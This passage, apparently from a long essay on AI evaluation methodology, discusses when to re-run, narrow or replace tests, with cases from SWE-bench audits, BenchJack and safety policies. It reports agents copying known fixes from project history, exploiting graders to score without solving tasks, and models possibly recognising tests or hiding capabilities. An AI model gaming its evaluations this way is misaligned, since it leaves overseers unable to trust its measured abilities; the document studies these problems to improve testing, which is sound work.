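Both events are changes in what the company is running. No trigger covers the discovery that a published test was defective. The regular reports could still include such a discovery, because staff must look for methodological weaknesses in each draft before the executives approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that they may recognize tests more often than it believes. Either condition would undermine the report's conclusions, but the policy sets no fixed response to either.

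The Risk Report also differs from a round of tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, notes that these reports go beyond the company's system cards by assessing overall risk. The policy requires each report to present evaluation results and other evidence, but it doesn't set a date for repeating any particular evaluation.

Earlier rules at the other two leading American developers also tied new tests to changes in the model. Under its May 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 covered new frontier models, unexpectedly large jumps in capability, and deployment changes that made an existing model's old report no longer reasonably applicable. A developer can detect most such events from its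 own training and release records. A defect in a test is harder to write into a policy because somebody has to find it first.

Of the rules compared here, the EU Code's fifth ground therefore applies most clearly to a defective test. It is also among the vaguest triggers, probably because a misleading test is harder to define in advance than a sixfold increase in compute. Many different discoveries could show that a test was misleading.

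### Whether a clock is worth its cost

Full evaluations are slow. The Code suggests that, for most risks and methods, a team needs at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse its evaluations properly. If a company did this twice a year for several models and kinds of risk, many specialists would have less time to build better tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. In a review of that first year on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late because teams were still improving their elicitation. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

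So a tight schedule can produce the gaps it is meant to catch. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to meet the deadline and benefited from relaxing it, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic did disclose the missing techniques. The episode also shows a weakness in any rule that a developer writes for itself. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The board has to approve changes and the company publishes them, so nobody can alter the rule quietly after a bad result, but outsiders can't stop the company from changing it.

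During the drafting of the EU Code, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page industry paper, objected to a fixed schedule of reporting every six months on whether a developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. It called these expectations "not risk-based" and predicted that they would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. It proposed updates only when a "major shift" in a model's risk profile made them necessary.

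Microsoft wrote the paper. Its German subsidiary sent a copy to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, as recorded in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The formal round of comments on the draft had already closed on 15 January, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

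Re-running evaluations on a fixed schedule is useful because the schedule doesn't depend on a risk estimate that may be wrong. A company learns about its model's risk profile largely from its tests, so if the tests miss a failure, the profile will look stable. The customer-service team would have reported no major shift. Microsoft is right, though, that a fixed schedule ignores risk. If neither the model nor the test has changed, a new run will produce much the same number, and reporting it will add little.

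The final Code moved partway towards Microsoft's position, though the paper may not have been the reason. Developers now assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think something has materially undermined them. The six-month interval still applies to reports on the most capable models, with the exceptions for unchanged and safer models. A better exception would excuse the developer only if both the model and the evidence were unchanged.

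By April 2025 Microsoft had sent the same ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which doesn't repeat the six-month objection. In it, Microsoft asks for the removal of a separate "adequacy assessment" for each model, arguing that other measures make it redundant. It also asks that developers be required to run multilingual evaluations only in languages they claim to support. Under that rule, the customer-service company would have to run the second-language test only if it had advertised the language, even though 3% of requests arrive in it.

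### Re-running until the system passes

Any rule that calls for re-runs also raises the chance of a lucky pass. If a system that ought to fail has a probability *q* of passing any one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in *k* runs is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a system has a 10% chance of passing a single run by luck, its chance of passing at least one of three runs is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The customer-service test is stricter, since an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 2% would pass a single run of 2,000 prompts just under 5% of the time, but repeating the test raises that chance too.

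| Number of runs | Chance of at least one pass if each run has a 10% chance | If each run has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |

These figures assume the team draws fresh prompts for each run. If it reuses the same prompts, some of the random variation is the same in every run, and the chance of a lucky pass in three runs is between 10% and 27%.

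Few teams would knowingly run a test ten times and publish the best result. They are more likely to bias their results by correcting errors selectively. For example, an assistant fails, and someone checks the failures for grading errors, finds a real one, fixes it and runs the test again. The fix is legitimate, but if the assistant had passed, nobody would have checked, and errors that helped it would have stayed in. Over many evaluations, the results of a team that inspects only failures will drift towards passes, even if every correction is honest.

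The team should decide in advance what justifies a re-run and how many runs to do, then report every run. It has to apply the same inspection rule after a pass as after a failure. If the repair invalidates an earlier run, the team should leave that run out of the new estimate but still publish it and explain what was wrong.

Results from all valid runs should be pooled. Suppose the team plans three runs of 2,000 prompts and counts 38, 28 and 41 failures. The second run alone would pass, with an upper limit of 1.9%. Pooled, the three runs have 107 failures in 6,000 prompts, about 1.8%, with an upper limit of 2.1%, so the assistant fails. Requiring a pass in every run would also prevent a lucky pass, but it would fail good systems too often. A system with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass all three only 73% of the time.

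The EU Code covers part of this. Under Measure 7.3, a Model Report must include all evaluation results that bear on the model's risks, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer that ran a relevant test three times and reported only its preferred run would breach the Code. But the Code doesn't require developers to say in advance how many runs they plan, so the AI Office would have trouble telling a planned third run from one added after two disappointing results.

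## The view that the claim should be narrowed or the test replaced

A re-run helps only if the test measures what the conclusion is about. If it measures something else, even a careful second run repeats the error. On this view, the team should narrow the claim or replace the test.

Suppose the customer-service team's grader passes any reply that agrees with the company's help pages. Some customers write in because the help pages didn't solve their problem, and the assistant sends them the same instructions again. The grader passes those replies. Even if the team added the second language, drew fresh prompts every six months and pooled several planned runs, it might still report a rate near 0.8%. That would be a good estimate of how often the assistant contradicts the help pages, but the company wanted to know how often it fails customers.

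### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem early because they test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the test names. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of it. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME problems won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, however many of those problems it includes.

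*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The customer-service company could score several versions of its assistant and count how many customers of each version wrote again about the same problem. The test fails the first check if the better-scoring versions don't have fewer repeat contacts, and it fails the second if the scores mostly follow how polite the replies are. Both checks need more than one version, which may be why teams so often skip them.

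### Two true results and a false conclusion

Reynolds warns against chaining sound results and uses "projectibility" to mean whether results from observed cases justify a particular claim about unobserved ones.

In Reynolds's invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study of an application that searches a legal database and drafts memos, lawyers who review the drafts catch 99% of the fabricated citations. Suppose the application also overlooks a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. A fifth of the finished memos would then be seriously defective, even though both results are true. Neither result covers these omissions, because the benchmark doesn't test searching and the lawyers check only the citations that are in the drafts.

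Repeating either study would give the same 90% or 99%. Reynolds's method is to list the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for each study and see where they differ. Here the outcome changes from correct answers to fabricated citations, and neither study measures omissions. The firm would need a new measurement, such as checking each memo against an independently compiled list of authorities.

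Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds also gives an example of a narrowed claim. An employment-law group in Ontario considers a tool for only two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice is reasonable. It measures defects in finished memos on its own requests. Good results would support using the tool for those requests. They would not show that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general, but the firm doesn't need to know that.

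### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case for replacement concerns tests of programming. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a bug report from an open-source project and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the original human fix, determine whether the change passes. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which it published in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

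By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 problems had material faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch need not share. In one case, they required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

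The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose those problems for being hard to pass, and faulty problems are hard to pass. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the full 500 even without counting any faults in the 362 unaudited problems. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated. If no honest solver could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three percentage points above the record.

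OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test problems or answers in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used information from release notes for a later version of the software to work out a requirement that the problem never stated. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the set, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were contaminated, so the size of the effect is unclear.

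The two faults make each other worse. Overly strict tests fail models that work from the description alone, while a model that has memorized the original fix supplies the unstated details and passes. As scores rise, more of the improvement may come from memorization. Correcting the tests would fix the strictness, but neither re-scoring nor a full re-run on the same problems would remove the contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

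### The replacement had faults too

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, longer and harder than the old ones, and the best models' scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and AI agents investigated each one several times by running tests and reading the code. Researchers then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

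The audit sorts the flaws into four types:

- Overly strict tests reject patches that work.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and a solver couldn't reasonably guess.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass.
- Misleading prompts ask for one thing while the tests require another. In one task that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes, the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

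Low-coverage tests raise scores while the other flaws mostly lower them, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The engineers also found low coverage more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1%). Since both reviews looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, OpenAI's estimate excludes faults in tasks the filter did not flag.

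The episode is awkward for people who favour replacement, because SWE-Bench Pro was itself a replacement and inherited a weakness from its predecessor. Its makers had built it in much the same way, from the history of existing software projects. Developers wrote each of the tests in those projects to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution. OpenAI named no successor this time, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

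Even with faultless hidden tests, a 60% score would not fully support the usual conclusion that an AI agent "resolves 60% of real software issues", because a project's maintainers also care whether code is readable and follows their conventions. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged).

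METR concludes from this only that reading a score as a measure of usefulness can overstate how useful agents are without more prompting or human feedback. It doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of mergeable work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Anyone who already has a SWE-bench score can narrow their claim in the same way, to "passes the hidden tests on 60% of these tasks", without running anything.

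### A ranking that changed with the test

In June 2026, before OpenAI's second audit appeared, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE as one of the three tests in its Coding Agent Index. According to The Decoder, the firm did so because some models had been copying the correct solution from a project's history. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. After the change, its index score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

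Copying seems to have been common. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access. The old ranking therefore partly reflected which agents looked up answers. That doesn't prove the new ranking is right, but a buyer who used the old index to choose between those two agents relied on a difference that disappeared along with one component of the index.

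The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also found agents looking up fixes, but it kept the test, hid the project history and blocked the main code-hosting site. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways to look up fixes. These restrictions were a reasonable response to copying, but they don't help when a task's instructions contradict its tests.

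Artificial Analysis has since used both remedies. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that in October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer would merge the change and so supports a different claim. In November it moved another component, Terminal-Bench, to a corrected version with the same 66 tasks and better graders, and only re-scored the agents' saved work.

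### Flaws that patches can fix and flaws they can't

Whether a team should repair a test or replace it depends a good deal on where the flaw lies. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. BenchJack automatically searches a benchmark for ways to score points without doing the work. It found 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

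A coding agent then patched each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched the patched versions from scratch, its exploit rate (the share of tasks it could pass by cheating) had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put those four through three rounds of attack and repair. The rate fell below 10% on all four and reached 0% on OSWorld and WebArena, which test the use of desktop software and websites.

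SWE-bench Verified and the version of Terminal-Bench in the study were among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable because of their basic design. The agent works in the same environment as the grader, or the grader trusts output that the agent can influence, so closing one route leaves others. To fix this, the maintainers have to rebuild the grading so that the agent can't reach it. Even a 0% exploit rate means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and some may remain.

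SWE-Bench Pro was one of the four repairable benchmarks, and its maintainers repaired it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks one by one. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. It also moved grading to a clean copy of each task's environment that the agent could not access. Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found ways to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks without properly solving them, though it supplied a fix for each.

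By the time the benchmark was repaired, the best agent could solve 99.4% of its tasks. The repaired version can still distinguish a weaker system from the leaders, but it can hardly rank the leaders themselves. A team that wants to rank them needs a harder test, even if this one has no remaining flaws.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A test can be secure against cheating and still give credit for something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Benchmarks for "AI scientists" typically give an agent a dataset and a question, then compare its answer with a fixed key. People take a correct answer as a sign that the agent analysed the data. Zhang and Li (2026) checked this assumption in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, using 18 questions about single-cell biology, in which researchers measure gene activity in individual cells.

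For each question, the researchers made altered copies of the data and ran the same agents on all of them. One copy left the relevant evidence intact, others removed it, and others reversed it so that the data supported a different answer. Agents built on Claude models were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data. Only 41% of their runs gave the right answer, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

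The grader made the problem worse by rewarding the expected answer even when the evidence didn't support it. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still received 77% of the credit, because many gave the expected answer from memory or by ruling out the other options. When the evidence was reversed, in nearly nine cases out of ten, an agent that followed the data scored below one that ignored it. Language-model judges, which could read a condensed record of the analysis, graded in much the same way.

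This result follows partly from the experiment's design, since the grader kept the original key and had no information about the edits. On the real data, the agents' answers were correct. A scientist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology, although most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The sample is also small. But the experiment shows that a correct answer on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent analyzed the data, and running the agents again on the original files would not have revealed this.

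Changing the test worked better. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Smaller repairs each fixed part of the problem. For example, letting agents answer that the data were insufficient more than halved the credit they got when evidence was missing, but didn't help when evidence was reversed. A team that can't redesign the questions can still narrow its claim to "answers these biology questions correctly".

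### Comparability and convenient retirements

The drawback of replacing a test is that scores on the new one aren't comparable with scores on the old one. A government tracking how fast models improve loses its trend line, and a company can't tell whether this year's assistant is better than last year's. Worse, a developer could retire any test that makes its product look bad and give construct validity as the reason.

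OpenAI's second audit invites that suspicion. Its agent had done badly on Artificial Analysis's version of SWE-Bench Pro, and soon afterwards OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. But there is good outside evidence that the faults were real. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, and the repair team, which included staff of Scale AI, the company that released the benchmark, changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That count is broader than OpenAI's and includes 223 tasks where only the grading files changed. Without such evidence, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the faults.

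Developers may also be tempted to keep a flawed test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have little reason to give up one that makes their models look good. The paper proposes that whoever retires a benchmark should publish the reasons and the evidence, explain how to read past results, and number the versions. Government bodies or industry panels could retire a test without its makers' agreement, and the makers could appeal. The rule of treating passes and failures alike helps here too. If the customer-service team would drop the help-page grader after a bad result, it should also drop it after a good one.

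Teams can recover much of the lost comparability by running some of the same systems on both the old and new tests. Bean and colleagues recommend this for any benchmark that revises an older one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch re-evaluated key models when it changed its testing setup for the benchmark in February 2026, and by default it now shows only results from the new setup. Re-running older models is possible only while teams still have access to them. The comparison also isn't worth preserving if scores rose partly because models had memorised the answers, since an unbroken trend line would then mislead people more than a broken one.

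Narrowing a claim avoids these problems, but a company can put the careful wording in a technical report and leave the broad claim in its advertising.

### Signs that favour each response

A team can decide whether to rerun a test by imagining a perfect run of it, in which every planned item is present and the grader applies its own rules correctly. If that run would answer the question, the team should repair the test and run it again, or re-score the stored answers. If it wouldn't, the problem is in the claim or the test itself.

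| What the team finds | What this favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test suits the claim, but some items are missing or wrongly graded | Re-running or re-scoring | The missing second language; Terminal-Bench's corrected graders |
| The result is right for what the test covered, but people read more into it | Narrowing | Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject |
| Models have probably seen the answers | Replacing | SWE-bench Verified |
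| Scores stay high without the material that the answers should depend on | Replacing or redesigning | The single-cell biology questions |
| New exploits keep appearing after each round of patches | Rebuilding the grading, or replacing the test | Benchmarks in which the agent can reach the grader |
| The best systems score close to 100% | Replacing, if the aim is to rank them | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |

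A good replacement test can take months to develop, but a team can narrow its claim the same day. The customer-service company could restate its result as "contradicts the help pages on fewer than 2% of requests" and ask whether it would release the assistant on that basis alone. If not, it should hold the release until it has a test of whether customers' problems get solved.

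## Can the effect of an untested failure mode be bounded?

Suppose the help-page grader is sound and the only fault in the customer-service test is the missing second language. The team can then calculate how much the omission could distort its result, as long as the test set is otherwise representative and the team knows what share of real use is in that language.

Write *w* for the untested share of use, *p* for the failure rate in the tested share, *r* for the unknown failure rate in the untested share, and *T* for the limit. Then:

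overall failure rate = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *r*

Nobody knows *r*, but it has to lie between 0 and 100%. The overall rate must therefore lie between (1 − *w*) × *p* and that figure plus *w*, a range exactly as wide as the untested share. The conclusion changes only if *r* is above a break-even value:

break-even *r* = [ *T* − (1 − *w*) × *p* ] ÷ *w*

Since *p* is an estimate, the team should use its upper limit. The Wilson method gave about 1.2%. A Poisson calculation, which is common for rare events, gives a slightly more cautious 1.215%. At that rate, the main language contributes at most 0.97 × 1.215%, or 1.18 percentage points, to the overall rate. That leaves 0.82 points for the second language, which makes up 3% of use, so the assistant would have to fail on about 27% of second-language requests to push the overall rate above the 2% limit.

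If the gap covers less than about 0.8% of use, as with the gift-wrapping questions, it can't push the system over the limit even if every case in it fails (*r* = 100%).

Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The team would learn nothing about *r* from more prompts in the main language. They could get a single number by assuming that the assistant does equally well in both languages, but Manski calls extrapolating from an assumption that nobody can defend "wishful extrapolation".

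Worst-case bounds work better here than usual because the missing share is small and the team only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 2%. People often complain that such bounds are too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up for that reason.

### A medical trial with missing patients

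Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they lose track of patients. In a tipping-point analysis, they solve a bound for the value at which the conclusion would change, as *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains.

The ETHOS trial compared inhalers for people with chronic lung disease. Patients on a three-drug inhaler died less often over a year than patients on one of the two-drug inhalers, but the investigators didn't know whether 384 of the 8,509 patients were alive at the end. Martinez, Rabe and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* that the result would lose statistical significance if those of the 384 on the three-drug inhaler died at six or seven times that treatment group's earlier rate after withdrawing. That may be unlikely,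 but people who drop out of a trial are often the sickest.

The investigators found out what had happened to 354 of the 384 patients without repeating the trial. They had clinics contact patients and relatives, searched public records and hired a tracing firm. With only 30 patients still missing, the death rate after withdrawal would have had to be more than 220 times the earlier rate. Several of the researchers worked for AstraZeneca, which makes the inhaler, but an outsider with the data could check the calculation.

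### How small a probe can be

A break-even rate of 27% is so high that the team can test for it with very few prompts. If the assistant fails on a fraction *r* of second-language requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper limit after a clean probe:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten prompts this is about 26%, just below the break-even rate. Larger gaps need larger probes, because the break-even rate falls.

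| Untested share of use | Break-even failure rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None: even total failure is harmless | 0 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 3% | 27% | 10 |
| 10% | 9% | 32 |
| 30% | 4% | 77 |

The argument now rests on two limits, 1.215% for the main language and 26% for the second. Each has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. A team that wants 95% confidence in both can set each limit at 97.5% confidence. The limit for the main language then rises to 1.3%, the break-even rate falls to about 25%, and the probe needs 14 clean prompts.

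Such a small probe often raises a false alarm. If the assistant fails on 5% of second-language requests, the overall rate is safe, but the assistant still has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten prompts. The team can't keep adding prompts until the figures improve, for the same reason it can't re-run the whole evaluation until the assistant passes. It could instead plan 16 prompts from the start and allow one failure. That still puts *r* below the break-even rate, and this assistant would pass 81% of the time.

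Ten clean prompts also support only the claim about all requests combined. An assistant that failed on a fifth of second-language requests would still have an overall rate under 2%. To claim a rate below 2% for that language as well, the team would need 149 clean prompts.

Harmless gaps can add up. Two untested kinds of request that each make up 0.5% of use are harmless individually, but failure on every request of both kinds would raise the upper limit to 2.2%. The team should therefore keep a running total of the untested shares of use and stop dismissing gaps on size alone once it reaches 0.8%.

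### Grave failures

The formula counts every failure equally. *From More to Better* (2026), on how companies use experiments and evaluations, says that whether a weakness should block a launch depends on how often users encounter it and how serious the consequences are. Rare but damaging failures may justify blocking a launch even when average quality improves.

The team can allow for this by giving each failure in the gap a weight *s*, relative to an ordinary failure, and treating the 2% as a limit on weighted failures. This divides the break-even rate by *s*. If second-language customers mostly ask about safety recalls, and a wrong answer to them does ten times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the break-even rate falls from 27% to 2.7% and the probe needs 108 clean prompts instead of 10. With a weight of 100, it needs about 1,100.

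Sampling becomes impractical for the most serious failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had newer OpenAI models write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, to predict how often each model would misbehave after release. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher. By the arithmetic above, ruling out one behaviour at that rate takes about 100,000 clean conversations. If a single failure could do unlimited harm, no number of clean conversations would be enough, because a failure too rare to appear in any sample could still account for most of the expected harm.

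### Bounds for rankings

Rankings need a different bound because a flawed item can affect both systems' scores. Suppose one system leads another by *d*, measured as a share of all the items, and a share *f* of the items is flawed. The flawed items contributed at most *f* to the lead, which happens if the leader passed all of them and the other system passed none. Removing them can therefore reverse the ranking only if *f* is greater than *d*.

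Correcting flawed items can change the gap more than removing them, because an item that counted for the leader may count for the rival once corrected, which moves the gap by two items. Correction can reverse the ranking only if twice the share of flawed items, 2*f*, is greater than the lead, *d*. If 3% of items are flawed and the lead is five percentage points, removing the flawed items can't change the order, but correcting them could.

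The team can tighten the first bound a good deal if it has stored both systems' answers. Flawed items that both systems passed or both failed do not affect which system leads, so the team needs to count only the flawed items that one system passed and the other failed.

When many items are flawed, the bounds protect only very large leads. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so a lead there would have to be 16 points to be safe if the flawed items were removed, and 33 points if they were corrected. A smaller lead may still hold. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting image labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points but hardly changed the order of models. But in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), 16 agents that turn questions into database queries moved by five places on average after correction, and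 one went from 14th to 5th. So when a lead is too small for the bounds to protect, a team has to re-score the models to find out whether the order holds.

The rule also assumes that every system answers the same items and that each item counts once. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users vote between two models' answers, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower, which counts heavily against a strong model.

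Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so two random faulty votes would not necessarily have had the same effect. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. The organisers of a vote-based ranking can get the equivalent of the bound by removing the suspect votes and refitting the scores.

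### Whether a re-run is worth its cost

A gap that could change the conclusion may still not justify a full re-run. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce the expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 4% chance that closing the gap would reverse its decision to release the assistant, and that a wrong release would cost $500,000. Ignoring the gap then has an expected cost of $20,000 (4% of $500,000). A re-run can't save more than that, so the company shouldn't pay $30,000 for one. If a wrong release would cost $5 million, the re-run could save up to $200,000 and would probably be worth $30,000.

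These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the re-run always gives the right answer. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses the value of perfect information only as an upper bound, then considers what could be learned from the particular experiment. It recommends against a pilot whose information is worth less than it costs, unless someone states another good reason for it. For a re-run, a regulator's requirement might be such a reason.

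The company must also be able to act on what it learns. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight while its production system changed only three times. It is unclear from the record whether the engineers were overstretched or the firm bundled its changes, but either way a problem could go unfixed long after it was found. If the customer-service company would release the assistant whatever the re-run showed, and had nobody to fix it, the re-run would be useless.

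It is usually better to run a probe first. At $500, it pays for itself if it has a one in forty chance of catching a problem with an expected cost of $20,000. Its result also changes how much a re-run is worth. Suppose the assistant's second-language failure rate is either 5%, which is harmless, or 30%, which would reverse the decision, and the company assigns its 4% probability to the second. If the assistant passes all ten of the probe's prompts, that probability falls to about 0.2%, and a re-run is worth at most about $10,000 even with $5 million at stake. If it fails at least one, the probability rises to about 9%, and a re-run could be worth $46,000 with only $500,000 at stake, though a larger probe would probably answer the question for less.

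The weak point is the 4%, which is a guess by a company that would rather not delay the launch. An outside reviewer can instead divide the cost of the re-run by the possible loss to find how likely a reversal must be to justify the re-run. With $500,000 at stake, the re-run can be justified only if the chance of a reversal is above 6%. With $5 million at stake, the threshold is 0.6%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 0.6%.

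A company that counts only its own losses will test too little if its customers bear most of the harm. Some of what it learns from a test also has no obvious monetary value. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that the informational value of an evaluation has several dimensions, so no single number can rank one evaluation against another. The paper proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if nothing else is at least as effective and less burdensome, a criterion that doesn't require a monetary value. By that criterion, a full re-run is unnecessary if a probe would answer the same question.

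### When nobody knows the untested share

The team could look up the second language's 3% in its logs. It can't do that for a kind of failure nobody has thought of, so the formula has no value for *w*.

Statisticians have a partial answer in the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 6 of the assistant's 16 failures were each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next request produces a new kind of failure is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. If all 16 were variations on two mistakes that each occurred more than once, the estimate would be zero.

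A team that keeps checking this estimate and stops testing when it looks low enough will tend to stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that stays valid under repeated checking. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value, such as 5%. The gambler's money grows a little after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks sharply when one appears. Once the money has grown twentyfold, the team can rule out a chance of 5% or more with 95% confidence, because the money would rarely grow that much if the chance were really that high. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times.

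The guarantee takes a lot of data. Li and colleagues simulated testing with a set of about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures a language model had helped sort into 538 kinds. At the start, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. Using a cheap automatic judge for most of the labelling cut the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

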